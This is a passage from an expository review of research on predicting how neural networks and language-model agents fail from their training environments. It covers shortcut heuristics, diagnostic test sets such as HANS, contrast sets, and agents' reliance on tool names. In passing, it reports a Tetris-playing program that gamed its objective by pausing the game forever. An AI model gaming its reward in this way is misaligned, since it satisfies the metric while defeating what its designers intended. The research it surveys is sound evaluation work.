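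In a small experiment, Geirhos and colleagues trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always at the top left or bottom right. The network could have used shape, location or the number of white pixels, since the stars were larger. Any of these would have worked on the training pictures and on new pictures of the same kind. When the researchers moved the shapes, accuracy fell to chance, which showed that the network had learned location. A convolutional network, which is designed to respond to a pattern the same way wherever it appears, could not have relied on location.

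Geirhos and colleagues conclude that networks always learn the easiest solution. Which solution is easiest depends on the architecture, the training data, the measure of error and the method of adjusting the network, and they acknowledge that researchers do not yet understand how these interact. Until someone can measure ease independently of what a network learns, calling the learned rule the easiest may explain nothing. The account still gives forecasters a reason to list the features that occur together in the training data and to test the network on cases where they don't. McCoy and colleagues go further by predicting which cases will be harder.

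Sometimes a training task is simple enough that researchers can work out from it which shortcut a model could learn. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, studies a map with several arms leading out from a centre. The model has to write out the arm that ends at a given target. Only the first step is hard, because each later point follows from the one before. In ordinary next-word training, the model receives the correct earlier points each time, so it can predict nearly all of the answer by following the arm, without learning how to choose one. A model that relies on this shortcut has to guess the first step, so with five arms it should pick the right one 20 per cent of the time. Frydenlund reports that standard language models do no better than such guessing. This failure was already known, but researchers can test the explanation by changing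 the number of arms and checking whether the success rate changes as predicted.

### When there is more than one training objective

McCoy and colleagues consider only next-word prediction, and not later stages of training, because it made up most of a model's training. They warn that it may not be the only cause of the effects they found. Any system that models text might favour likely sentences, and any system that learns from examples might do better on common tasks.

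With o1, they could no longer set the later training aside. They attributed its improved scores to reinforcement learning and its remaining bias to next-word prediction, and concluded that a full analysis has to consider every kind of training. This explanation is reasonable, but it would have fitted almost any result. If the bias had disappeared, they could have said that reinforcement learning had overcome it. To predict the outcome, they would have needed to know how much each kind of training would contribute.

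There is no simple rule for inferring a model's weaknesses from its training task. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) tracks how models interpret "some" as training proceeds. People often take "some" to mean "some but not all", although logically it means only "at least one". The table shows how often models chose the everyday meaning when they answered without reasoning first.

| Model family | Later training | Before | After |
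|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 | Imitating written reasoning | 75.6% | 39.7% |
| OLMo-3 | Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 75.6% | 78.2% |
| Tülu-3 | Learning from preferences between answers | 46.2% | 14.1% |
| Qwen | Imitating written reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 | 41.0% | 85.9% |

Training OLMo-3 and Qwen to imitate written reasoning changed them in opposite directions, so no one could have predicted even the direction from the type of training alone.

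In other cases, the type of training does seem to matter. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) compares two ways of training models to answer questions about what characters in a story think and feel. The researchers changed a few words, such as "like" to "dislike", to reverse the correct answer. Accuracy fell by 17 and 14 per cent in models that had learned by imitating correct answers, but by 8 and 5 per cent in models trained with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning seems to have reduced the use of shortcuts without eliminating it.

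Reinforcement learning can also create shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues mention a program that was supposed to learn to play Tetris but learned to pause the game so that it could never lose. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) describes a possible conflict between next-word training, which encourages a model to use any hint in its instructions, and later training, which is supposed to make it do what the user intends. If a hint reveals an answer that the user doesn't want the model to use, the forecaster has to know which kind of training has the stronger influence.

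The prediction changes again if the model can run computer code. McCoy and colleagues expect such a model to do well on their tasks, since a program decodes rot-12 as easily as rot-13. They noticed informally that GPT-4 did much better when it ran code. But the model has to decide to use the tool, so its performance again depends on which strategy it selects. In 2023, they asked GPT-4 to rate the difficulty of 15 questions it had just answered wrongly, on a scale from 1 to 10, and it gave every question a 1. An agent that used code only for questions it rated as hard would have tried all 15 without it.

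Newer agents may be better at this. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) argues that agents can already recognise when they need a tool. Its tests include ciphers graded partly by familiarity, with rot-13 rated easy, other shifts medium, and invented substitutions hard. To predict how often an agent will fail on such ciphers, a forecaster would need to know how often it runs code, how often the code works, and how often it decodes the message correctly without code. The theory about likely text applies mainly to the last of these.

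## Test sets built to expose a suspected heuristic

A forecaster who knows only that a model learned to predict the next word can say which ciphers it will find harder, but not which rule it uses to decode them. To identify the rule, researchers can make a guess and check it with a diagnostic test set, which contains cases where the suspected heuristic and the correct rule give different answers. The method has five steps:

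1. Find a regularity in the training data, such as a feature that nearly always accompanies one answer.
2. State a heuristic that would exploit this regularity.
3. Write cases on which the heuristic and the correct rule disagree, and similar cases on which they agree.
4. Fix the expected pattern of errors.
5. Test the model.

The fourth step checks whether the model is using the heuristic or is just confused. On yes-or-no questions, a confused model should score about 50 per cent whether or not the heuristic gives the correct answer. A model that uses the heuristic should score close to 100 per cent where the heuristic gives the correct answer and close to zero where it doesn't.

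### Three heuristics for judging whether one sentence follows from another

In an early and influential example, *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied models that read two sentences and judge whether the second must be true if the first is. Researchers at the time often trained such models on MNLI, a collection of about 393,000 sentence pairs. Paid workers had written the second sentence of each pair, and an easy way to write a sentence that follows from another is to reuse its words.

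McCoy and colleagues suspected that models trained on these pairs would learn three heuristics:

- With the lexical overlap heuristic, a model accepts the second sentence if all its words appear in the first. It would wrongly conclude from "The doctors visited the lawyer" that "The lawyer visited the doctors".
- With the subsequence heuristic, it accepts any unbroken run of words from the first sentence. It would conclude from "The senator near the lawyer danced" that "The lawyer danced".
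- With the constituent heuristic, it accepts any complete grammatical unit of the first sentence, such as a clause. It would conclude from "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" that "The actor slept".

They then counted the training pairs that supported or contradicted each heuristic. A model that always followed the lexical overlap heuristic would get 2,158 of the relevant pairs right and 261 wrong. The errors are less than 0.1 per cent of the training set, so learning a better rule would barely improve the model's training accuracy. About half of the 261 pairs also had a negation in the first sentence but not the second, such as "I don't care" and "I care". A model could get these right with another shortcut, by rejecting any pair that differs in this way.

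The test set, called HANS, contains 30,000 sentence pairs built from 30 templates. Each heuristic gives the right answer for only half of its pairs. McCoy and colleagues chose nouns and verbs that made every sentence plausible, so a model could not succeed just by rejecting absurd sentences such as "The book read the student".

The strongest of the four models tested was BERT, which Google released in 2018. It scored 84 per cent on the ordinary MNLI test.

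| Heuristic | Training pairs for and against | BERT's accuracy where the heuristic is right | BERT's accuracy where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 and 261 | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 and 72 | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 1,004 and 58 | 98% | 16% |

The other three models scored 11 per cent or less wherever a heuristic gave the wrong answer. One of them ignored word order, so "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors" were the same input to it. Anyone who knew this could have predicted with certainty that the model would fail to tell the two sentences apart.

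The sentences were harder for people than ordinary MNLI pairs, but difficulty alone can't explain the models' errors. The 95 online workers who answered part of the test scored 75 per cent where the second sentence followed from the first and 77 per cent where it didn't. Three linguists averaged 97 per cent.

These results support an ecological account better than the story about unreliable tools did, because the training counts describe the environment independently of the failures. But the prediction was not entirely new, since other researchers had already found signs of the lexical overlap heuristic, and McCoy and Linzen had run a pilot study of one kind of subsequence.

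Some more specific expectations also failed. McCoy and colleagues thought a model that processes sentences as grammatical trees might be especially prone to the constituent heuristic, but the one they tested did better on those cases than two of the other models. BERT also followed the heuristics unevenly. It was never right when the subject and object were swapped, but it was right 39 per cent of the time on pairs such as "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" and "The presidents saw the tourists".

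### The same training data, different rules

BERT's score of zero on swapped subjects and objects came from a single training run. In a follow-up, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen trained 100 copies of BERT on MNLI. Every copy started from the same Google-trained model and differed only in its random seed, which set both the order of the training pairs and the starting values of the small part that produces the final answer.

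| Test | Lowest copy | Average | Highest copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MNLI test | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| Swapped subject and object | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Added phrase ("The judge behind the manager saw the doctors", so "The doctors saw the manager") | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Passive ("The senators were helped by the managers", so "The senators helped the managers") | 0% | 1% | 4% |

On average, two copies gave the same answer to 93 per cent of the questions on the ordinary test. Nobody could have used that test to predict which copies would correctly handle sentences with the subject and object swapped.

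Differences between copies of the same model limit any prediction that relies on the training environment alone. All 100 copies had the same architecture and learned from the same sentences, yet individual copies failed on anything from 34 to 100 per cent of swapped sentences. The training data encouraged the lexical overlap heuristic but did not determine whether a given copy would adopt it. A developer who trains only one copy therefore could not reliably predict its failure rate from the average, which was about 81 per cent.

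The forecast would have been much safer for passives, since every copy failed on at least 96 per cent of them. The seed therefore matters for some constructions and hardly at all for others. Researchers couldn't tell which were which from the counts of training pairs for each heuristic, so they had to train many copies.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can reach many solutions that work equally well on MNLI, and that which one it reaches depends on chance. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) gives this idea some support, describing later work that divided the 100 copies into those that relied on word overlap and those that used grammar. The two groups lay in separate basins, which are regions of possible settings where the model makes few errors, with worse settings in between. Researchers might therefore be able to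 use a new copy's internal settings to tell which kind of rule it has learned before giving it any diagnostic questions, though they would first need some tested copies for comparison.

### Other reasons for failing

A model can fail a diagnostic test without having learned the suspected heuristic. It may never have learned the grammar the test requires, or its training data may have contained too few examples of a construction to show how that grammar matters.

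Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, changed the training data to test two explanations of BERT's failure on HANS. If BERT had not learned the relevant grammar, it would need many examples of each construction, and training on one would do little for the others. If BERT had learned the grammar but had not needed it for MNLI, a few examples of one construction should help with several.

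Min and colleagues added about 1,200 sentence pairs to BERT's training data in which the subject and object had changed places. BERT's average accuracy on cases where the lexical overlap heuristic gives the wrong answer rose from 28 to 73 per cent, and its score on the ordinary test stayed the same. It also improved on constructions that the new pairs did not contain, including sentences with an added phrase such as "behind the manager", where accuracy rose from 41 to 89 per cent. Adding control pairs with randomly shuffled words and random answers did not help. The improvement therefore depended on the grammatical information in the new pairs, not simply on their being unusual.

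For most constructions, this supports the view that BERT already represented the grammar but had not learned to apply it to this task. Accuracy on passives, however, reached only 13 per cent even with the added pairs. BERT's representation of passives may have been too weak for a small change in the training data to help.

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, turned this kind of intervention into a general check. They take a model that has failed a diagnostic test, train it a little more on similar cases, and test it again on both the ordinary and the diagnostic questions. There are three main outcomes:

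- The model now does well on both tests. The original training data probably lacked the relevant cases. This happened when the researchers had made the questions harder by adding "and true is true" to a sentence. One model closed more than 90 per cent of the gap after 100 examples.
- Neither score changes much. The model itself probably has a weakness, as seemed to be the case with misspelled words.
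- The ordinary score falls. The diagnostic cases may then conflict with the original data or contain shortcuts of their own.

A test of numerical reasoning had the third outcome. One model closed the whole gap after training on 100 examples, far too few to learn arithmetic. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules could answer more than 80 per cent of the test correctly. For example, 35 per cent of the questions contained "more than" or "less than", and 95 per cent of these had the same answer. The extra training probably taught the model a shortcut for the test.

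Researchers can also make sure beforehand that a test is fair. Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019), in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, call a test fair only if the training data are sufficient to support the generalisation it requires. HANS partly ensured this by using only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in MNLI in each relevant grammatical pattern. Geiger and colleagues built artificial data sets that provably met their standard, and ordinary neural networks still failed. Lack of data cannot explain those failures, but the results do not identify the rule the networks used instead.

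### Reasons for passing

A high score can be misleading too. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs built from the HANS templates to the training data, BERT scored 100 per cent on every part of HANS. It could have done this by learning the templates.

They checked by leaving some templates out of the training data. In one case, the training data included pairs where the first sentence was passive and the second did not follow from it, but no passive pairs where the second did follow, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors". BERT's accuracy on the missing kind fell from 100 per cent to zero. It had probably replaced one heuristic with another, rejecting the second sentence whenever the first was passive.

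Training BERT on all the templates did help it with other researchers' sentences, which compared two people or animals. Where word overlap was misleading, its accuracy rose from 28 to 73 per cent on short sentences, like most of those in HANS, but only from 26 to 33 per cent on long ones.

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed a stricter test of success. A contrast set is an existing test question plus one or more slightly edited versions, usually with a different correct answer. For instance, replacing "once" with "before" in a sentence about an astronaut's career reverses the order of two events. A model handles the set consistently only if it answers the original and every edited version correctly.

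Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten existing tests. On one reading test, a model scored 80 on the original questions and 54 on the edited ones, and got every version right in 39 per cent of the sets. The researchers also compared people's scores on original and edited questions for four of the tests. People did about as well on both in three of them, and 7 points worse on the edited questions in the fourth.

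Scoring the versions together also helps to show how a model fails. One program had to decide which earlier word a phrase belonged to, as in "demanded talks with great urgency" and "demanded talks with local US commanders". It was right for 65 per cent of the original sentences and 46 per cent of the edited ones. If success on one version had been independent of success on the other, it would have got both right in about 30 per cent of pairs (0.65 × 0.46), but it did so in 17 per cent. The program tended to make the same choice in both versions, even though the edit had changed the correct answer.

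Researchers can build a contrast set without suspecting a particular heuristic, so it can expose failures that nobody predicted. For the same reason, it often doesn't show which rule the model used. Gardner and colleagues also point out that a contrast set can show that a model's rule is wrong but can't confirm that it is right, since nobody can write every similar question. They recommend that researchers choose beforehand which features of language to test, and that they write the edits without looking at a model's answers. Otherwise, the questions may reflect one model's quirks.

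### Tests of recent models

Researchers often can't inspect a commercial language model's training data, which makes the first step of the method difficult. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by creating the regularity themselves. They suspected that models learn to associate a sentence's grammatical pattern (its sequence of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech) with a particular topic. In their example, a model answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" and also to the nonsensical "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same pattern.

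Researchers trained models from the OLMo-2 family on about 21,600 examples in which each kind of fact had its own grammatical pattern. The largest model completed 94 per cent of the facts correctly in their usual pattern, but only 40 per cent when they appeared in a pattern used for another kind of fact. Memorising which names go together would have worked in any pattern, so the model had not simply done that. It also gave the expected answer 93 per cent of the time when key words were replaced with their opposites, so meaning seemed to matter little.

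But accuracy fell to 13 per cent when random words filled the usual pattern. A model that relied only on the pattern should have done well there, so this one must also have used something else.

Shaib and colleagues then tested models that they had not trained. They described the scores to expect if a model relied on memorised names, particular words or grammatical patterns. When GPT-4o judged the sentiment of short texts, its accuracy on reworded instructions was 69 per cent for familiar patterns and 36 per cent for unfamiliar ones. This is much weaker evidence, because they couldn't confirm that GPT-4o had trained on these patterns and instead counted a pattern as familiar if the model answered correctly with it and unfamiliar if it didn't. Their description of the training environment therefore depended on the result it was supposed to explain. A model that fails with one wording will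 often fail with a synonym too, so accuracy was likely to be lower on the "unfamiliar" patterns whatever the cause. Shaib and colleagues also do not report registering their predictions before the tests.

*DiagnosticIQ* (2026) describes a test with a clearer prediction. Its questions are about rules that recommend maintenance on industrial equipment. The researchers reversed the comparisons in each rule, such as changing "greater than" to "less than", so that the old recommendation no longer followed, and added "None of the above" as the correct answer. A model that recognises the general shape of a rule should keep the old answer, while one that reasons about the conditions should switch. Claude Opus 4.6 kept the old answer 63 per cent of the time and chose the correct one 21 per cent. Two other models also mostly kept the old answer. Another possible explanation is that models tend to avoid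 "None of the above", which researchers could check with questions where that option is obviously correct.

A question that spread on social media in February 2026 asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommended walking, although the car has to be there. The question led to a more thorough test. *BrainBench* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 40 per cent on questions with this kind of unstated physical requirement. It attributes the errors to a habit learned from ordinary text, in which people usually walk to places nearby. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers offered it after they had the scores.

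Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, noticed that the answer "drive" is also ambiguous evidence. A model might give it because the car must be at the car wash, or because it always prefers the more cautious option. To tell these apart, they wrote two versions of each of 100 everyday choices. In one version, an unstated requirement rules out the tempting option. The other removes that requirement with a small edit, such as replacing a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp.

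Li and colleagues define selectivity as p − q, where p is the share of answers that choose the cautious option when the requirement applies, and q is the share that choose it when the requirement doesn't apply. A model that always says "drive" gets every question right when the requirement applies, but its selectivity is 0.

| Model | Cautious answers when the requirement applies | Cautious answers when it does not | Selectivity |
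|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

All ten models in the study applied requirements that were absent more often than they missed requirements that were present. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on the questions where a requirement applied but fourth on selectivity. The human figures are somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to choose the questions.

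Li and colleagues registered their main analysis in advance and recorded a digital fingerprint of each batch of questions before seeing any model's answers to it. They relaxed a rule that raters had to find a question very natural for it to be included, but they based this change on the ratings alone. Their finding that models still struggle when an object has to be at the destination was not part of the registered analysis. On these questions, models chose the cautious option 73 per cent of the time, compared with at least 92 per cent for other kinds of requirement. However, the same weakness had appeared in their earlier, less carefully controlled test of 14 models, so they did not find it only by searching the new data.

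They also varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly seven models preferred "walk" to "drive". If a model's decision depended on the car having to be there, distance should make no difference. But every model's preference for walking faded with distance, much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop. Needing the car only made driving more likely by roughly the same amount at every distance. GPT-OSS-120B correctly recommended driving to the car wash, but its answers followed the same pattern, which the original question alone would not have revealed. It had only a weak preference for walking to begin with, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

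*Entertain, then Cancel*, a study of how models interpret "some" and "or", went further in registering predictions. Before the main runs, it recorded its hypotheses, the thresholds for success and the results that would count against them. Several predictions failed, and the paper reports these along with the others. The study also planned four ways to correct the models' interpretations, including adding a sentence at the start of the reasoning and further training on the model's own correct answers. None met the standard set for it during development.

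## When tool names and interfaces change

Renaming a tool can reveal what an agent has learned about it. Suppose an agent has learned to shop online with a command called "click". It may have learned what the command does, or only that writing "click" tends to lead to success. Either way, it makes the same calls until a developer renames the command "press". An agent that reads the new description can then carry on, while one that relies on the old name will fail. To predict which agents will fail, a forecaster would have to tell from the training environment which of the two things an agent has learned.

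### Changing only the names

In February 2026, Gu, Li and colleagues tested agents in this way in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, using a method they call PIPE. They took 16 environments from two collections, AgentBench and AgentGym, including online shops, simulated households, a science laboratory called SciWorld, a database and several word games. They renamed the actions in each environment but left the tasks and the actions' descriptions and effects unchanged. A small program translated the new names back for the environment. An agent that used an old name received an error message.

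Each environment had two renamed versions. One used synonyms, such as "find" for "search". The other used meaningless codes such as "z1", so the agent had to rely on the descriptions. If s₀ is an agent's score with the original names and s₁ and s₂ are its scores with the new ones, the effect of renaming is

Δ = (s₁ + s₂)/2 − s₀.

Gu and colleagues were mainly interested in agents that developers had fine-tuned on recorded trajectories. A trajectory is the full sequence of actions and observations from one attempt at a task, usually by a stronger model. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, teaches the agent to imitate that model. Developers often test the agent in the environment where they recorded the trajectories, so the action names are the same in training and testing.

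AgentLM is a family of models fine-tuned on AgentBench trajectories. On WebShop, the online shop, AgentLM-14b scored 61.2 with the original names, 4.4 with synonyms and 3.1 with codes, so Δ was about −57. GPT-3.5, which did not have this fine-tuning, improved from 46 with the original names to 56 with synonyms and 51 with codes.

Those two models differ in many other ways, so the AgentGym results are a fairer comparison. Gu and colleagues fine-tuned four models and tested each one before and after. Averaged over ten environments, renaming lowered scores by about 2 points before fine-tuning and about 8 points after it. In SciWorld, Qwen3-8b's score fell from 60 to an average of 53 before fine-tuning, and from 86 to 63 after it. The fine-tuned model still did better with the new names than the original model did, so it had learned something about the tasks as well as the names.

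The fine-tuned agents also failed as they would if they relied on the old names. One kept writing "click" after receiving a message to use "press" instead. When the SciWorld actions were renamed, each of the four fine-tuned models averaged between 4 and 14 uses of old names per task. Before fine-tuning, none averaged more than 0.15.

However, old habits don't always come from the recorded trajectories. In SQLGym, where agents write database queries, Gemma3-4b used the old format nearly seven times per task before fine-tuning and less than once afterwards. The old format was the label programmers usually put at the start of a block of database code, so the model had probably seen it many times in ordinary text.

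### Measuring a preference for the old names

To measure how strongly an agent prefers the names it was trained on, Gu and colleagues offered it both sets at once. Each action had its original name and a synonym, and both worked. They ran every test twice, listing the original names first in one run and the synonyms first in the other. Their measure, Interface Reliance, is

IR = exp[(1/K) × Σₖ ln((oₖ + α)/(sₖ + α))],

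where K is the number of tasks, and oₖ and sₖ are the numbers of times the agent uses original names and synonyms in task k. The constant α, usually 1, prevents division by zero. An IR of 1 means no overall preference, and a higher value means that the agent favours the original names.

Suppose an agent uses the original names 7, 3 and 15 times in three tasks and the synonyms 1, 3 and 0 times. With α = 1, the three ratios are 8/2 = 4, 4/4 = 1 and 16/1 = 16. Their product is 64, so IR is the cube root of 64, which is 4. An ordinary average would be 7, because the third task would count for much more than the others.

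In SciWorld, IR ranged from 2.7 to 7.7 for the four fine-tuned models and from 0.2 to 1.1 for models without the fine-tuning. The highest value was 15.5, for AgentLM-14b in AgentBench's household environment, ALFWorld. This value depends on α, so it does not mean that the model used the old names exactly 15.5 times as often as the new ones. It was 29.8 with α = 0.5 and 8.3 with α = 2, as we would expect from an agent that uses old names 14 or 15 times per task and almost never uses the new ones.

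Models can also prefer a name without this fine-tuning. GPT-3.5 had an IR of 2.7 in the operating-system environment, higher than AgentLM-14b's 1.4. One of the original names there was "bash", the usual name for that command-line program.

### Does the number of tools predict the damage?

Gu and colleagues propose that an agent fine-tuned on many tools with few examples will take a shortcut and memorise the tools' names, while an agent with few tools and many examples, or long and informative ones, will learn what the tools do. They support this with results showing large performance drops in SciWorld and ALFWorld, which have many tools, and small drops in SQLGym and the crafting game TextCraft, which have few.

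Gu and colleagues drew up the rule after seeing the results, so the same results can't test it independently. The results can still show whether the rule fits the environments they did not pick as examples. The table uses their figures for AgentGym and averages Δ over the four fine-tuned models.

| Environment | Renamed actions | Recorded trajectories | Trajectories per action | Average Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
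| SciWorld | 26 | 2,120 | 82 | −26.2 |
| ALFWorld | 13 | 2,420 | 186 | −18.9 |
| WebShop | 2 | 3,930 | 1,965 | −10.5 |
| Movie | 1 | 215 | 215 | −8.1 |
| TextCraft | 3 | 374 | 125 | −5.8 |
| Weather | 19 | 311 | 16 | −5.6 |
| BabyAI | 8 | 810 | 101 | −4.1 |
| Wordle | 1 | 955 | 955 | −3.0 |
| SQLGym | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 | +0.1 |
| Maze | 4 | 215 | 54 | +1.5 |

A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Ranking the environments by number of actions gives a correlation of 0.42 with the size of the drop. This is in the right direction, but with ten environments it would have to be about 0.65 to make chance an unlikely explanation. Ranking them by trajectories per action, which is closer to the full rule, gives a correlation of 0.01. Counting steps instead of trajectories, to allow for longer trajectories containing more examples,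 makes the fit worse, at −0.25.

Weather is the hardest case for the rule. It has 19 tools and only 16 trajectories for each, so agents should have memorised the names, but the fine-tuned models almost never used an old name. The size of Weather's drop is uncertain because Weather and Movie have only 20 test tasks each, so a single task is worth 5 points.

The rule does worse on AgentBench. The three environments with only two renamed actions, WebShop, ALFWorld and Database, had the largest average drops for the AgentLM models, at 53, 13 and 10 points. KnowledgeGraph, with seven renamed actions, had an average drop of 7 points. Across the six environments, the rule gets the order of the drops nearly backwards, with a rank correlation of about −0.8 whether we use the number of actions or the trajectories per action.

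Part of the trouble is that Gu and colleagues count tools by the number of names they changed, which may be quite different from the number of things an agent has to learn. ALFWorld has 13 tools in AgentGym and two in AgentBench, although both versions involve household tasks. In AgentGym they renamed commands such as "open" and "heat", while in AgentBench they renamed only the labels "THOUGHT" and "ACTION", which mark the parts of the agent's reply. A forecaster would need to decide how to count tools before seeing any scores.

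WebShop provides the best support for the part of the rule about supervision. Both collections include it with the same two actions, but AgentBench supplied 351 trajectories and AgentGym 3,930. Models trained on the smaller set dropped by an average of 53 points, compared with 10 for those trained on the larger one. The models also differed, so the extra trajectories may not explain the whole gap.

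Longer training also helped sometimes. Gu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8b for eight passes over AgentBench trajectories and tested it after each pass. On Database, the gap between scores with the old and new names widened at first and then narrowed. In a similar experiment on SciWorld, the gap remained throughout. A developer who tracked only the score with the original names would have missed both patterns.

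### WebShop and Database

If AgentLM fails on WebShop because it depends on the old names, it should favour them when both sets are available. But AgentLM-14b had an IR of 1.00 there and AgentLM-70b had 0.93. The formula allows several explanations:

- The agent made hardly any valid calls. With no calls of either kind, the ratio is α/α = 1. Its score in this test should then be low.
- It used whichever name came first in the list. The two runs would cancel out, but each run alone would show a strong preference.
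- It could use either name, but needed to see the old ones in its instructions to recognise the kind of task. It should then score well in both runs.

A later WebShop experiment confirms that a small change can ruin an agent's performance. In *One Task, Many Interfaces*, Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (October 2026) found that AgentLM-7B's score fell from 78.9 to 5.5 when "search" and "click" became "find" and "press". But the same model scored 75.7 when an adapter replaced the names with neutral labels such as "function_01" and translated its calls back. This is puzzling because we would expect a model that had simply memorised "search" and "click" to fail there as well. One possible explanation is that the adapter let the old names through, which PIPE did not.

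The Database results are a problem for any rule based only on the environment. AgentLM-70b fell from 42 to 2 with synonyms and to 13 with codes, while AgentLM-14b stayed at 38 and AgentLM-7b improved slightly. All three learned from the same trajectories, so neither the number of tools nor the amount of supervision can explain why only the largest model's score collapsed. The 100 copies of BERT showed that models with the same training data can learn different rules, and here the models also differ in size. Gu and colleagues nevertheless give Database as an example of an environment where fine-tuned agents are fairly robust.

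The agent also failed in a different way. In the Database case that Gu and colleagues print, it answered a question about Olympic medals with the column heading "Total", without looking anything up, and then invented further questions and answers. It did not use an old name, so someone who had correctly predicted failure on Database might still have expected the wrong kind.

### Renamed parameters and added tools

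Developers also edit tool descriptions, rename parameters (the labelled inputs that a tool needs) and add new tools. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) call such changes interface drift when the original tools still do the same things. They tested Qwen3.5-9B on 300 tasks in which it had to read a conversation and call the right tool.

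| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated examples in the description | 76.0% | 74.7% |
| Renamed or reordered parameters | 76.7% | 76.0% |
| One extra tool with an overlapping description | 75.7% | 71.0% |
| All three | 76.3% | 71.3% |

Baseline scores vary by a percentage point from run to run, so the first two changes may have had no effect. The extra tool accounted for nearly all of the drop in scores. Chattopadhyay and colleagues did not rename the tools, but their results suggest that small changes in wording matter less than adding tools.

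They attribute the harm to confusion between tools, but we would expect confusion alone to produce complete calls to the wrong tool. In the main run with all three changes, the model failed 22 tasks that it had previously got right. In 20 of them, the call was invalid or incomplete, for example because it lacked a tool name or a required piece of information.

Such errors are easy to detect. When a checking program reported what was wrong with the model's call, accuracy rose from 71.7 to 81.3 per cent. On a second set of 200 tasks with more severe changes, it rose from 58.0 to 80.5 per cent. In separate runs, asking again without this feedback added only 1 or 2 percentage points.

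Tajdini and colleagues added a second version of the correct tool, giving the familiar name to the slower or more expensive version and a new name to the better one. An agent that chooses by name should then pick the worse tool. They tested Qwen2.5-3B after ordinary reinforcement learning on tool calls, and its accuracy fell from 73 to 29 per cent, even though the user had asked for the cheaper or faster option. When they instead added an unrelated tool with a similar name, accuracy fell by less than 1 percentage point, so most of the harm came from putting the familiar name on the wrong tool rather than from lengthening the list.

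Qwen3.5-4B, a newer model, kept its accuracy of 85 per cent when the user asked for the better option. Its accuracy fell to 60 per cent when the user only asked for a description of the tools before the agent acted. The second result is harder to interpret because a user who has expressed no preference about cost or speed might not mind which tool the agent chooses.

Marking errors can also make an agent appear to fail when it was correct. Tajdini and colleagues found that a standard marking program sometimes compared the agent's call with the first tool in the list. Adding a tool could therefore cause the program to mark a correct call as wrong, so they changed it to check against the intended tool.

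Misleading names had a similar effect on many other models. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 199 tasks and altered versions of them. Typing errors and reworded descriptions lowered each model's score by less than 5 percentage points. Misleading names, or labels about cost and speed, lowered scores by about 40 points on average. Models often chose a tool whose name suggested efficiency, even though its description listed a higher cost. Larger models were not consistently better. In one family, the score dropped 43 points for the model with 8 billion parameters and 51 points for the one with 32 billion.

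These studies lead to different forecasts for renamed and added tools. Gu and colleagues' results suggest that renaming a tool poses the greatest risk to agents fine-tuned on the old names, and that some will keep using those names. Adding a tool leaves the old names working, so an agent that prefers them may ignore the new tool. This does no harm unless the new tool is better or the old name now calls a worse one. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) lists an expected type of error for each kind of change, such as confusion between neighbouring tools when their names become more alike. For a renamed tool it lists incorrect tool selection, which is broad enough to cover both choosing another tool and calling one that no longer exists.

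### Training on more than one interface

If agents rely on names because the names never change in training, developers can vary the names during training. Zhou and colleagues trained a small model on altered versions of its training tasks. The drop in accuracy caused by misleading names and labels shrank from 45 to 33 percentage points, while accuracy on unaltered tasks stayed about the same.

Tajdini and colleagues argue that such training leaves a gap. It rewards the agent for succeeding with each interface separately, so the agent can learn a separate shortcut for each. Their method, Cross-Interface Policy Regularization, also rewards consistency:

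1. Replace every tool's name with a neutral label such as "function_01".
2. Make a second version of the interface with new labels, a different order and a worse copy of each tool.
3. Compare the probabilities that the agent gives to matching tools in the two versions, and penalise any difference.

The penalty is

D = Σₐ p(a) × ln(p(a)/q(a)),

where p(a) is the probability of choosing tool a in the altered version and q(a) is the probability of choosing its counterpart in the neutral one. Suppose that an agent chooses between two tools with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 in the neutral version, and 0.6 and 0.4 in the altered one. The penalty is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. If the probabilities match, it is zero.

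Tajdini and colleagues reasoned that if this removed shortcuts, it should help with kinds of change that the agent had not met in training. It should also do better than varied training alone, without lowering accuracy on the original tasks. They tested this on 13 new kinds of change, including typing errors and the cheaper and faster tools. For Qwen2.5-3B, average accuracy on the altered tasks rose in stages:

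| Training and names | Average accuracy on altered tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original names | 40.6% |
| Ordinary training, neutral names in the test | 49.5% |
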